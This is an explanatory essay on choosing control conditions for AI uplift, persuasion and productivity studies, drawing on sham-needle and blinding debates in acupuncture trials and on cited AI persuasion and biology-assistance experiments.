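# Designing credible control conditions for AI uplift and persuasion studies

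## What a control condition does

A control condition is whatever the comparison group in an experiment receives instead of the treatment being tested. In medicine, it may be a dummy pill, an older drug or nothing. In studies of how AI affects people, it may be a search engine, a human helper, an older chatbot or a chat about an unrelated topic. Researchers report the difference between the groups, so the result depends as much on what the comparison group receives as on the treatment.

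Three kinds of AI research depend on such differences. A human uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. In the trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, some novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and the internet, and others with the internet alone. A persuasion study measures how far a message or conversation moves people's opinions or behaviour. A productivity study measures how AI changes the speed or quality of ordinary work. The categories overlap, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* because some of these experiments find no gain.

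A recent persuasion experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. Other participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI persuader moved opinion about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online as persuaders, and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters.

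In a follow-up, the researchers slowed the AI to human writing speed, limited its replies to about 50 words, and coached the debaters. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The coached debaters scored 9.7 points higher than the neutral chat, so the slowed AI must have done so too. Someone could accurately report either that this AI shifts political opinion by almost ten points or that it has no advantage over a well-prepared person, depending on which condition they used as the control.

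### The missing outcome

Each participant in an experiment has an outcome they would show with the treatment and another they would show with the comparator, which is the general name for what the control group gets. Nobody can observe both in the same person at the same time. Statisticians call the unobserved one the counterfactual, and they settle for averages:

ATE = E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c)]

Here ATE is the average treatment effect, Y(t) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(c) is the same person's outcome with the comparator, and E is the average over everyone in the study. The ATE is the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment, minus the mean outcome if everyone had the comparator.

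Randomisation lets researchers estimate both averages. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the two groups will resemble each other on average, even in characteristics that researchers never thought to record. The control group's mean can then stand in for what the treated group's mean would have been without the treatment. The US FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) describes two versions of this counterfactual: what would have happened to patients without the test treatment, or with a different treatment already known to work. Comparing the treated group with each of these measures a different effect, and researchers still have to choose between them when they randomise.

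A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Take one treatment and two comparators, c₁ and c₂, in the same experiment. The gap between the two results is

(E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c₁)]) − (E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c₂)]) = E[Y(c₂)] − E[Y(c₁)]

Because the treatment has dropped out, the step from 8.2 points to about 13 in the persuasion experiment is simply the 4.7 points by which ordinary people outperformed the neutral chat, and it contains no information about the AI. This algebra holds within one experiment, but between experiments the participants, the issues and the AI usually change as well. The same thing happens when the comparator is another way of using the same model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation with GPT-4o beat a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o by 2.94 points, or 41%. Those two figures imply that the message was worth about seven points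 and the conversation about ten. The 2.94 points measure what conversation adds, but the ten is more relevant for a reader worried about AI persuasion in general.

A control group to which researchers do nothing may not be possible, so they have to choose a baseline. *Althea* (2026), a paper on a fact-checking assistant, points out that asking people to evaluate a claim makes them think about it. The researchers therefore used two baselines, one in which people read unrelated news and another in which they checked the claim unaided. Existing technology also complicates the choice. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed observed that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any estimate of an assistant's effect is relative to some older tool. When the AI company Anthropic tested whether its models help people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, it reasonably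 chose to give the control group basic internet resources, explaining that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

Measuring uplift without a control group still requires an estimate of what would have happened without the model. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its technical staff, who estimated their own productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between jobs. But each person also had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, and there is no way to check these imagined counterfactuals against each other.

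### What an untreated comparison leaves mixed together

Suppose the control group gets nothing and knows it. If participants were randomly assigned and both groups ran over the same period, the comparison already accounts for influences such as illnesses that clear up by themselves, skills that improve with practice, and news events that shift everyone's opinion, because these affect both groups and cancel out. The remaining difference between the groups still combines more than one effect.

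- The specific effect is the part that the ingredient under test causes. For an AI system this might be the content of its answers.
- Attention and time come along with most treatments. A patient who sees a practitioner every week gets an hour of someone's interest. A participant with a chatbot may spend longer on the problem just because there is something to talk to.
- An expectancy effect is a change in outcome caused by what a participant believes the treatment will do. A novice who thinks AI makes laboratory work feasible may persist after a failed attempt where another would give up.
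- A demand effect is a change in answers or behaviour caused by participants guessing what the researchers want to find. Someone who has just argued with a chatbot about immigration, and then sees the same opinion question again, can work out that the researchers are looking for movement.
- Disappointment belongs to the control group. People who signed up hoping to use a new AI system, and who learn that they will be using a search engine, may put in less effort or leave early.

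Disappointment is easy to overlook because it affects the control group's score, not the AI group's. Suppose novices score 60 on a task with AI and would ordinarily score 50 without it, but the control group is disappointed at not getting AI and scores 45. The researchers would report an effect of 15 points, of which 5 came from the control group's disappointment. Being denied AI can also bias the estimate downward, if people in the control group resent it and try harder to prove that they can manage without AI.

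The effect of expectancy and the specific effect of an AI system don't simply add up, because expectations can change how much people use the system. A person who expects a lot from it will probably ask it more questions and so receive more of the specific effect, while someone who expects nothing may hardly open it. Subtracting a separately measured expectancy component from the total would therefore be a mistake in many designs, even if researchers could measure that component perfectly.

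### Placebos, shams and blinding

Medicine mainly deals with the mixture by giving the control group an imitation treatment. The FDA describes a placebo as a treatment that looks identical to the real one but lacks the test drug, such as a tablet with the same taste, colour and size. Comparing the drug with a placebo cancels out the benefit people get from thinking they have taken medicine, but the guidance warns that this is neither the placebo's only nor its major benefit. If nobody can tell the groups apart, staff treat them alike, patients drop out at similar rates, and doctors judge symptoms by the same standard. The effects of these factors then cancel out too, as do the effects of disappointment about group assignment.

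A sham is an imitation of a treatment that leaves out the part believed to produce the effect. The term usually refers to procedures and devices, such as an acupuncture needle that retracts into its handle when the practitioner presses it against the skin. An active placebo reproduces the noticeable effects of a treatment without the ingredient believed to make it work. If a drug for depression dries the mouth, the control group might take something else that dries the mouth, so that this side effect doesn't reveal who received the drug.

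A placebo is one more value of c, not a true zero. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a pooled analysis of osteoarthritis trials in which placebo pills, injections and creams had different effects. The differences were large enough to change how effective the real treatments appeared.

The imitation works through blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. It matters whom:

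- Blinding participants stops them from reporting improvement because they know they got the real thing, as when drug and placebo tablets look the same.
- Blinding providers, the people who deliver the treatment, stops them from encouraging one group more. A nurse who hands out coded bottles cannot favour the drug.
- Blinding assessors protects the measurement. A specialist can judge photographs of a skin lesion without being told whose they are.
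- Blinding analysts removes the temptation to pick the time point or the exclusions that flatter the treatment. They can work on "group A" and "group B" until the analysis is final.

The phrase "double blind" does not specify who was blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, in which investigators had blinded 18 different combinations of people. It recommends naming the people who were blinded and avoiding the phrase unless it is defined.

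Blinding participants is difficult in AI studies because people know when they are using a chatbot. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought it was often infeasible. Graders and analysts are easier to blind, since a laboratory result or a written plan need not carry a label showing whether an AI helped. Blinding them is well worth doing, but it protects only the scoring. If a participant did better because having the AI made her try harder, her score will still reflect that extra effort.

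### Does the ingredient work, or does offering it help?

Whether that extra effort is a nuisance or part of what the study should measure depends on the study's purpose. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) wrote that they thought most trials of their day were badly formulated from the start because their designers had not decided which of two problems they were solving. Researchers run an explanatory trial to learn whether a particular ingredient works as they suppose, and a pragmatic trial to choose between courses of action by testing whether offering the treatment helps.

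Their opening example, retold in the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, is a trial of whether 30 days of chemotherapy would make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. One group gets the chemotherapy and then starts radiotherapy on day 31. If the aim is explanatory, the radiotherapy-only group should also start on day 31, so that the chemotherapy is the only difference between the groups. If the aim is pragmatic, that group should start on day 1, because no doctor who had decided against the chemotherapy would make a patient wait a month for nothing. The two designs could easily give opposite results, both of them correct. If the chemotherapy sensitises the tumour but the month's delay does more harm than the sensitising does good, the explanatory trial will favour the chemotherapy and the pragmatic trial will favour radiotherapy alone.

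Explanatory and pragmatic trials differ in how they handle patients' beliefs about their treatment, just as they do with the delay. In an explanatory trial, researchers use a placebo to make belief equal in both groups. In a pragmatic trial, they count belief as part of the treatment's effect and often leave patients unblinded on purpose, since patients in ordinary care know what they are taking. The disagreement existed before the terms did. In eighteenth-century Paris, Franz Mesmer offered to test his "animal magnetism" by comparing his patients with similar patients treated by orthodox doctors. Patients would be assigned at random, without blinding. The royal commission that investigated him wanted to know whether the magnetism existed, so it ran blinded tests and found no evidence that it did. Mesmer's comparison could not have answered that question, because his patients might well have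 felt better than the orthodox doctors' patients even if magnetism did not exist.

AI studies can be divided the same way, into pragmatic and explanatory. A government that wants to know whether a chatbot makes amateurs more dangerous has a largely pragmatic question. Real amateurs would know that they were using AI, and if the confidence this gives them keeps them working in the lab for longer, that persistence is part of the danger. A developer who says that a model's knowledge of biology raised participants' scores is making an explanatory claim, and the extra confidence could explain the scores instead. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a choice of interpretation, in which researchers can treat behaviour driven by expectation either as a confound or as an integral part of realistic AI use.

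A pragmatic trial can justify leaving only some of the effects listed earlier in its estimate. Expectations about AI can stay because people also have them outside the laboratory. Demand effects and disappointment over group assignment arise from the experiment itself, because participants may want to please the researchers or wish they had been assigned to the other group. Decision-makers don't want these effects in the estimate, whatever the trial's purpose.

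### Why acupuncture is a useful comparison

Acupuncture trials are a better guide to designing controls for AI uplift and persuasion studies than most drug trials, where a tablet can usually disguise the drug. Acupuncture patients feel the needles, and the practitioner treats them in person, with conversation and attention, knowing whether the treatment is real. Researchers have also long disagreed about what an inactive version would be. Nobody fully understands how acupuncture would relieve chronic pain, so nobody can be certain that a given sham leaves out the active part. The measured benefit depends on which control is chosen. *Influence of Control Group on Effect Size in Trials of Acupuncture* (MacPherson, Vertosick and colleagues, 2014) reports average benefits ranging from 0.17 standard deviations against sham needles that pierce the skin to 0.55 against routine care.

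Chatbots raise similar difficulties. Users notice the chatbot, its help arrives through a conversation, and it is unclear what a chatbot without the active ingredient would be. A weaker model still supplies information, and users will notice within a minute if a model refuses to discuss the task.

The comparison with acupuncture trials is imperfect in two respects. First, acupuncture trials for pain rely on patients' own reports, which expectations can strongly influence. The same is true of opinion ratings after a persuasive chat, but a participant's beliefs can affect whether a cell culture grows only through what the participant does at the bench. Second, it is harder to keep the control group from getting the treatment in AI studies. A patient in the control group of an acupuncture trial is unlikely to perform acupuncture on herself at home, whereas a participant in an internet-only group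 can open a chatbot on her phone that evening.

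## Sham needles in acupuncture trials

An acupuncturist inserts thin needles at chosen points on the body. Traditional theory places these points along meridians, channels that carry an energy called qi, though many practitioners now work without that theory. Most sham designs assume the modern Chinese style, in which the practitioner pushes each needle to a set depth and then manipulates it until the patient feels a dull sensation called *deqi*. The active ingredient could be the location, the depth, the *deqi*, or just the piercing of the skin. Controls in acupuncture trials leave out different combinations of these.

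### Controls without imitation needles

Patients on a waiting list get no acupuncture for the first weeks of a trial. MacPherson and colleagues describe two German headache trials in which these patients waited 12 weeks, with medicine for acute attacks but no preventive treatment. Chronic pain fluctuates, and people are most likely to join a trial when their pain is bad, so some would improve over 12 weeks even without acupuncture. A waiting list lets researchers subtract that improvement, but not the effects of attention, hope and disappointment.

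Patients in a usual-care control group can have any treatment they would ordinarily get except acupuncture. In a British trial for chronic headache, researchers assigned patients to "use acupuncture" or "avoid acupuncture" and left the rest of their care to their doctors. This design suits a health service deciding whether to add acupuncture to what it already provides. Other researchers specify the control group's care in detail. In a British trial for knee osteoarthritis, every patient received advice and up to six half-hour exercise sessions, and some also received acupuncture. Acupuncture can add less when the control group's care relieves more of the pain by itself.

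### Imitation needles

In needling at the wrong points, the practitioner inserts real needles where no acupuncture point is supposed to be. Both groups then get any general effect of piercing the skin, and the comparison isolates the effect of location. In shallow needling, also called minimal acupuncture, the practitioner barely pierces the skin and does not seek *deqi*. Researchers have usually combined the two methods. Of the nine trials with skin-piercing shams that MacPherson and colleagues analysed, eight used shallow needles away from acupuncture points. The difference between real and sham acupuncture in those eight trials measures the combined effect of location, depth and *deqi*.

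*Introducing a placebo needle into acupuncture research* (Streitberger and Kleinhenz, 1998) describes a blunt needle that leaves the skin intact and sits loosely in its handle. When the practitioner presses it down, the patient feels a small prick and sees the needle shorten as if it were entering the body, but it actually slides up into the handle. A plastic ring under a plaster holds it in place. The Park device also uses a telescoping needle, with a different applicator. Some researchers have used a simpler control, a blunt needle stuck into a foam holder.

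Streitberger and Kleinhenz tried both needles on 60 healthy volunteers. Of these, 54 felt penetration with the real needle and 47 with the placebo, and none suspected that a needle had failed to pierce the skin. But 34 felt the dull *deqi* sensation with the real needle and only 13 with the placebo, a difference that someone who knows acupuncture might notice. *A systematic review of sham acupuncture validation studies* (2024) tabulates a later study in which 11 of 14 pain patients correctly identified the placebo needle.

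Some researchers use a switched-off laser or electrical stimulator instead of needles. Neither device pierces the skin, and the laser doesn't touch it. *Is Sham Laser a Valid Control for Acupuncture Trials?* adds that researchers can easily keep the therapist from knowing whether the laser is on, which is very hard to do with needles.

Stephen Birch, an acupuncture researcher, classifies shams by whether they change the points, the technique or both. In *Sham acupuncture is not a placebo treatment* (2012), he argues that a trial that changes only one of these tests only that one, so researchers have to change both to test acupuncture as a whole. Streitberger (2010), in *Non-penetrating Sham Acupuncture*, likewise prefers to use the placebo needle away from acupuncture points, in case pressing on a true point has some effect. If real acupuncture does better in such a trial, though, researchers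 can't tell whether the location or the piercing made the difference. MacPherson and colleagues recommend keeping the points the same when the question is whether piercing matters.

### The German back pain trial

In the 2000s, ten German health insurance funds gave free acupuncture to 454,920 patients with chronic back pain, osteoarthritis or headache, on condition that researchers could use the outcomes. According to Kaptchuk's *Placebo Effects in Acupuncture* (2020), about three quarters of the patients reported marked or moderate improvement. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell how many would have improved anyway. German insurers also financed a series of large randomised trials.

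One trial in the German programme, *German acupuncture trials (GERAC) for chronic low back pain* (Haake, Muller and colleagues, 2007), compared three groups totalling 1,162 patients. The first group had real acupuncture, and the second had shallow needling away from acupuncture points. The third had conventional therapy under German guidelines, with ten visits to a physician or physiotherapist for exercise, physiotherapy or similar treatment. Patients in every group could take anti-inflammatory painkillers. Patients counted as responders if, after six months, they had improved by at least a third on a set of pain questions or by at least 12% on a measure of back function.

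The response rates were 47.6% with real acupuncture, 44.2% with sham acupuncture and 27.4% with conventional therapy. With fewer than 400 patients in each group, chance could easily produce the gap of 3.4 percentage points between real and sham acupuncture. The response rate with conventional therapy was 20.2 points lower than with real acupuncture and 16.8 points lower than with sham, and these gaps are too large to be plausibly due to chance.

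So the correct points, full depth and *deqi* made little detectable difference in the trial, but patients did much better with either kind of needling than with guideline care. *Real world research* summarises a smaller German back pain trial with a similar result. Among the trial's 298 patients, those given acupuncture did better than those on a waiting list, but no better than those given minimal acupuncture.

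### Pooling the trials

A single trial can miss a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers need about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

patients in each group. That comes to 63 for an effect of 0.5, but 392 for an effect of 0.2. Few acupuncture trials are that large, so an international group of researchers, the Acupuncture Trialists' Collaboration, pooled them. They asked for the raw data from every trial that met their standards, reanalysed each one in the same way and averaged the results.

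*Acupuncture for Chronic Pain* (Vickers, Vertosick and colleagues, 2017) updated the group's 2012 analysis of 29 trials and 17,922 patients with chronic pain. In the 2012 analysis, acupuncture beat sham by 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the condition, and beat controls without a sham by 0.42 to 0.57. The update brought the total to 39 trials and 20,827 patients and barely changed these figures. Acupuncture lost only about 15% of its advantage over no acupuncture in a year.

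Vickers and colleagues imagine a trial whose patients start with an average pain score of 60 out of 100. At the end, the average might be 43 without acupuncture, 35 with sham acupuncture and 30 with real acupuncture. If halving one's pain counts as a response, the response rates would be about 30%, 42.5% and 50%. Sham acupuncture would then raise the response rate by 12.5 percentage points over no acupuncture, and real acupuncture would raise it by another 7.5.

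The results behind these averages differ widely by type of control. This table shows the results of the first 29 trials, which MacPherson and colleagues split by the type of control used. For the sham controls, the table leaves out three trials by a Spanish team, Vas and colleagues, whose effects were far larger than any other team's.

| Control group | Trials | Advantage of acupuncture in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
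|---|---|---|
| Sham needle that pierces the skin | 9 | 0.17 (0.11 to 0.23) |
| Sham needle that does not pierce | 4 | 0.43 (0.01 to 0.85) |
| Sham without a needle | 4 | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) |
| Care specified in the protocol | 5 | 0.29 (0.01 to 0.58) |
| Routine care | 13 | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) |

MacPherson and colleagues interpreted acupuncture's small advantage over piercing shams as a sign that piercing relieves pain even at the wrong place and depth, and they recommended against such shams. Acupuncture's advantage was smaller over a specified programme of care, which did not imitate acupuncture, than over a blunt needle. The intervals are wide, but a sham is evidently not always the harder control to beat.

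The recommendation looks weaker since the update. The 2014 estimate of the difference between piercing and other shams was 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.19 without the Vas trials. With more trials, Vickers and colleagues estimated it at 0.30, or 0.07 without the Vas trials (95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.24). That last interval includes no difference, but also a difference as large as acupuncture's average advantage over sham.

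The evidence about controls without a sham became stronger. How much acupuncture appeared to help depended mostly on how researchers treated the control group. Vickers and colleagues separated trials that restricted the control group's treatment, for example to anti-inflammatory tablets, from trials that allowed usual care or provided an intensive programme. Acupuncture's advantage was 0.65 standard deviations smaller against usual care than against restricted care, and 0.81 smaller against intensive programmes. They found no clear association between results and the style of acupuncture, the use of fixed or individually chosen points, or electrical stimulation of the needles. Of the treatment's features, only the number of sessions seemed to matter, and only in trials without a sham.

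### The argument that sham needles are active

Many acupuncture researchers think that sham-controlled trials understate acupuncture's effect because the control group receives a weaker dose of it. Lund, Näslund and Lundeberg (2009) argue in *Minimal acupuncture is not a valid placebo control in randomised controlled trials* that shallow needles and blunt needles both stimulate nerves in the skin, and that signals from these nerves affect brain activity in what they call a "limbic touch response". They also note that minimal acupuncture relieved patients as much as the full treatment did in migraine trials.

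Moving the needle to a "wrong" point may not avoid the problem. *Placebo response varies between different types of sham acupuncture* (2022), a randomised trial in neck pain patients, notes that in nearly all acupuncture studies these points lay only 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres from the right ones. A needle there may well stimulate much the same nerves.

Birch adds that shallow needling is a routine treatment in Japan, so a trial that uses it as a placebo is comparing two styles of acupuncture. In a Japanese trial, researchers treated triathletes' muscle soreness with press-tack needles that enter the skin by 0.6 millimetres. These athletes did better than a control group that wore identical-looking tacks that did not pierce the skin. Birch takes this as evidence that shallow needling is more than a placebo.

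This is better evidence than the physiology, because the two groups had similar reasons to expect relief. But it is one trial of soreness after a race, so it does not show that shallow needles relieve pain that has lasted for years.

### The argument that acupuncture theory has failed

Sceptics can accept the previous argument and still count GERAC as evidence against acupuncture. Acupuncturists train for years to find the right points and needle them correctly. If shallow needles elsewhere work about as well, that knowledge contributes little, whatever the needles do to nerves in the skin. Replying that the sham was active defends needling in general but weakens the theory about where and how to needle. A few acupuncturists have accepted this. Kaptchuk, who studies placebo effects, lists eight responses from the profession to the trials, one of which is that acupuncture theory needs re-evaluation.

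Real acupuncture's advantage over sham is about 0.2 standard deviations. Kaptchuk reports that critics consider this either too small to matter to patients or a product of imperfect blinding. The practitioner knows which needle is real and might be slightly warmer or more confident when using it.

A practitioner's manner can affect how many patients report relief. Kaptchuk and colleagues gave sham acupuncture to patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Adequate relief was reported by 62% of those with an attentive practitioner, 43% of those with a brisk, businesslike one, and 27% of patients who received no treatment. The difference of 19 percentage points between the two manners is more than five times the gap between real and sham acupuncture in GERAC. The experimenters deliberately made the contrast in manner large, whereas practitioners in an ordinary trial try to behave the same way with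 everyone. But even a small lapse might be enough to produce a gap the size of GERAC's.

Vickers and colleagues answer the complaint about effect size by comparing acupuncture with anti-inflammatory drugs, which beat placebo by 0.23 standard deviations in a pooled analysis of knee osteoarthritis. This comparison may be unfair to acupuncture, because sham needles may produce a larger response than the placebo pills used in drug trials. Kaptchuk cites a pooled analysis of 79 migraine trials in which 38% of patients responded to sham acupuncture and 22% to placebo pills. But patients who enrol in acupuncture trials may differ from those who enrol in drug trials, so the sham needles may not account for the whole difference.

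### Testing whether a sham is inert

The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can explain the same number. Let S be the specific effect of real acupuncture, f the fraction of it that the sham also delivers, and b the bias from imperfect blinding. If these simply add up, a trial measures

(1 − f)S + b

Suppose the result is 0.2 standard deviations. The specific effect S could be 0.4, with the sham delivering half of it and no bias, or S could be zero and the bias b could be 0.2. A trial with only a real and a sham group cannot distinguish these cases, however many patients it has. Researchers who use a weaker chatbot as a placebo for a stronger one also don't know how much of the effect the placebo delivers or how large the bias is.

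A sham can be a fair control even if it affects the body. Linde, in *Clinical research in acupuncture and the placebo concept*, requires only that a placebo have no direct physiological effect on the condition under study. Touch certainly excites nerves, but to disqualify the sham by this standard, Lund and colleagues would also have to show that a brief touch relieves migraine or back pain over weeks or months. Streitberger, who designed the placebo needle, concedes that researchers usually rely on theory to judge whether a placebo is inert, because testing this is difficult or impossible.

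In the 12 trials that had both sham and no-acupuncture controls, patients given the sham did better than those given no acupuncture by 0.39 or 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. Either an active sham or an inert one that patients believed in would produce this result, so the comparison cannot show whether the sham is active.

Comparing a sham with another placebo is more informative, provided that patients find both equally convincing. Kaptchuk and colleagues gave 270 people with persistent arm pain either sham acupuncture with the Streitberger needle or a dummy pill, and the needle reduced reported pain more. Kaptchuk explains this by arguing that an elaborate ritual is a stronger placebo. Birch thinks that researchers who read such results this way are mistaking the needle's physical effects for placebo effects. The trial's results don't show who is right, because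 the needle both touches the skin and involves a more elaborate ritual than the pill.

The comparison between shams that pierce the skin and shams that don't is ambiguous in the same way. Piercing may be physiologically active, which would raise f. It may also be more convincing, which would lower b. Either change would shrink acupuncture's advantage. MacPherson and colleagues considered the second explanation and rejected it, largely because Streitberger's volunteers could not tell the needles apart. Those volunteers were healthy and had never had acupuncture, so the result may not hold for patients who have.

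If blunt needles are active because they touch the skin, acupuncture should outperform a laser control, which touches nothing, by more than it outperforms blunt needles. MacPherson and colleagues found a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between the two kinds of trial, but with four trials of each, the confidence interval ran from −0.45 to 0.47. Better evidence comes from an asthma experiment that Kaptchuk describes, in which patients received a real inhaler, a fake inhaler, sham acupuncture or nothing on different days. They reported about as much relief from the fake inhaler as from the sham acupuncture. The fake inhaler is not thought to stimulate nerves, so an inert device can produce that much reported relief. The experiment doesn't show whether the same effect accounts for all of the relief from sham needles in chronic pain.

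A direct test would hold patients' belief in the treatment constant while changing what the sham does to the body, as the press-tack trial did. Researchers could also numb some patients' skin before applying a blunt needle. If the needle works through nerves in the skin, numbing should weaken its effect. The researchers would have to check that the numbed patients still believed in the treatment, since feeling no prick might make them doubt it.

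### When the claim becomes unfalsifiable

Birch's reading of a fertility trial shows how the argument that sham needles are active treatments can go wrong. The trial, by So and colleagues in Hong Kong, compared real acupuncture with the Streitberger placebo needle, applied at the same points, in women undergoing in vitro fertilisation. The women who had the placebo needle did significantly better. Birch concludes that gentle stimulation is more effective than heavier needling and that the placebo needle is a highly active treatment.

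Birch's objection to the design is reasonable. The researchers used the same points for real and sham needling, so they tested only the technique, and they acknowledged that their sham might not be inert. But the conclusion goes beyond the data. The trial had no untreated group, so the result could also have arisen by chance, or because the placebo needle did nothing and real needling made pregnancy less likely.

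If real acupuncture outperforms the sham, its defenders can count the trial as support. If the two perform equally, they can say the sham must have been active, and if the sham does better, that it must have been very active. A defender who accepts all three inferences cannot learn from a sham-controlled trial that acupuncture does not work.

A 2023 review of cancer pain trials, *Different Outcomes According to Needling Point Location Used in Sham Acupuncture*, found that acupuncture was significantly better than sham at other points but not significantly better than sham at the same points. The reviewers inferred that same-point sham is not a true placebo. They may be right, but the second result would also be expected if the extra stimulation in real acupuncture did nothing. The chronic pain trials are also evidence against the inference, because their shams at true acupuncture points never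 pierced the skin, and acupuncture tended to beat non-piercing shams by more than it beat piercing ones. *Is the location of the needling point in sham acupuncture* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2026) has since taken up the question for tension-type headache.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they attribute every benefit over sham to failed blinding and treat every null result as a refutation, no trial could support acupuncture. *Recent advances in acupuncture for pain relief* (2024) describes two trials that somewhat challenge this position. In a multicentre trial, 20 sessions of acupuncture prevented migraine better than both sham and usual care. In the other trial, 12 weeks of real acupuncture reduced the joint pain that some cancer drugs cause, and the benefit was still present 40 weeks after treatment stopped. A sceptic who attributes these results to inadequate blinding should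 be able to say what evidence of adequate blinding would change their mind.

Either side can make its claim testable by committing to predictions before the trial. Someone who thinks shams are active could name the sham they consider least active, say how far acupuncture should outperform it, and accept a smaller gap as evidence against acupuncture. They could also predict an order, such as deep needling at wrong points relieving pain more than shallow needling, and shallow needling more than touch. If that order does not appear in a large enough trial in which patients find all three equally believable, the result would count against the claim that shams are active.

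### The efficacy paradox

A treatment can barely beat its own sham and still help patients more than a treatment that clearly beats a placebo. Harald Walach, a psychologist who studies complementary medicine, named this the efficacy paradox. In a hypothetical example, a pill reduces pain by 30 points, 15 from its active ingredient and 15 from expectation and care. An elaborate procedure reduces pain by 40 points, 5 from its specific ingredient and 35 from the rest of the treatment. The pill beats its placebo by 15 points and the procedure beats its sham by only 5, but patients are 10 points better off with the procedure.

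GERAC seems to be a real case of the paradox, since real acupuncture beat sham by 3.4 percentage points and conventional therapy by 20.2. The paradox matters because the usual hierarchy of medical research, which *Circular instead of hierarchical* (Walach, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2006) describes, puts blinded, placebo-controlled trials at the top. Someone who ranked the pill and the procedure by such trials alone would choose the pill.

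The German insurers continued to pay for acupuncture after their trials. Vickers and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning by arguing that doctors and patients choose between acupuncture and no acupuncture, never between acupuncture and sham. They also argue that the benefits of the surrounding ritual are hard to reproduce in other ways. But the irritable bowel experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from the practitioner's attention, which other treatments could also offer.

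The size of the paradox in GERAC is uncertain because disappointment at not getting acupuncture may have lowered the conventional group's response rate below what guideline care achieves elsewhere. The addition in the invented example is also too simple. In the asthma experiment, only the real inhaler improved lung function, but patients reported about the same relief from it as from both placebos. Judged by those reports alone, the drug would have appeared to have no specific effect. A strong placebo response can hide an effective ingredient, so a small gap between a treatment and its sham does not prove that the ingredient is weak.

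The asthma results also limit what the paradox can justify. A patient who feels better after sham acupuncture but whose airways are still narrow needs the drug. Patients with chronic back pain mostly want to feel better, so a benefit from the ritual is worth having, as long as their ratings reflect their pain and not just politeness to the practitioner.

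## Blinding, expectation and active placebos in medicine

Acupuncture trials rarely blind both patient and acupuncturist, because the acupuncturist knows which needle is real. Some researchers have developed needles meant to blind the acupuncturist too. *Can acupuncture treatment be double-blinded?* (2015) describes a test of such needles on 67 people in pain after wisdom-tooth surgery, in which both the patients and the acupuncturists guessed whether the needle was real.

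### What a practitioner can pass on

Practitioners bias a comparison only if they treat the two groups differently. If they are equally warm to everyone, both groups' scores rise and the effect cancels out. The irritable bowel trial mentioned earlier, *Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008), shows how much a practitioner's behaviour can matter. The researchers assigned 262 adults to three weeks on a waiting list, sham acupuncture from a brisk practitioner, or sham acupuncture from a warm one.

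Both sham groups had six sessions with the same blunt needles, and the same four acupuncturists followed both scripts. In the brisk version, they spent under five minutes on introductions, saying they had read the patient's questionnaire and "knew what to do", and that they had instructions not to converse. In the warm version, they began with a 45-minute conversation about the patient's symptoms, life and ideas about the illness. They also said they had treated the condition successfully before and looked forward to showing that acupuncture was valuable.

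| Result at three weeks | Waiting list | Sham, brisk practitioner | Sham, warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average rating of change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Fall in symptom severity (500-point scale) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (100-point scale) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

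(Kaptchuk's later review gives the first two relief rates as 27% and 43%.)

The warm practitioner's patients did better than the brisk practitioner's on every measure. The evidence that the needling ritual alone helped is weaker. The brisk practitioner's patients did clearly better than those on the waiting list only on the single questions that asked patients whether they had improved or had adequate relief. On the longer questionnaires, which patients had also completed before treatment, chance could easily explain the difference.

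The warm script combined time, attention, empathy and an explicit promise of success, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. A reply to *Components of placebo effect* noted that the sham device doesn't control how hard the practitioner presses the blunt tip against the skin, so practitioners may also have pressed differently in the two groups.

*Practice, practitioner, or placebo?* (White, Bishop and colleagues, 2011) varied the practitioner's empathy independently of the treatment. The 221 patients, who were waiting for a hip or knee replacement, received real acupuncture, a retractable needle or a disconnected electrical stimulator, each with either a friendly or a businesslike consultation. Empathy made no detectable difference. Patients with businesslike practitioners reported 3 mm less pain on a 100 mm scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

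One reason may be that White and colleagues told patients beforehand about the two styles of consultation, whereas Kaptchuk and colleagues did not. In interviews, patients dismissed a practitioner's coldness as part of the study. The one interviewee who had not realised this thought her practitioner was "bored stiff with the job".

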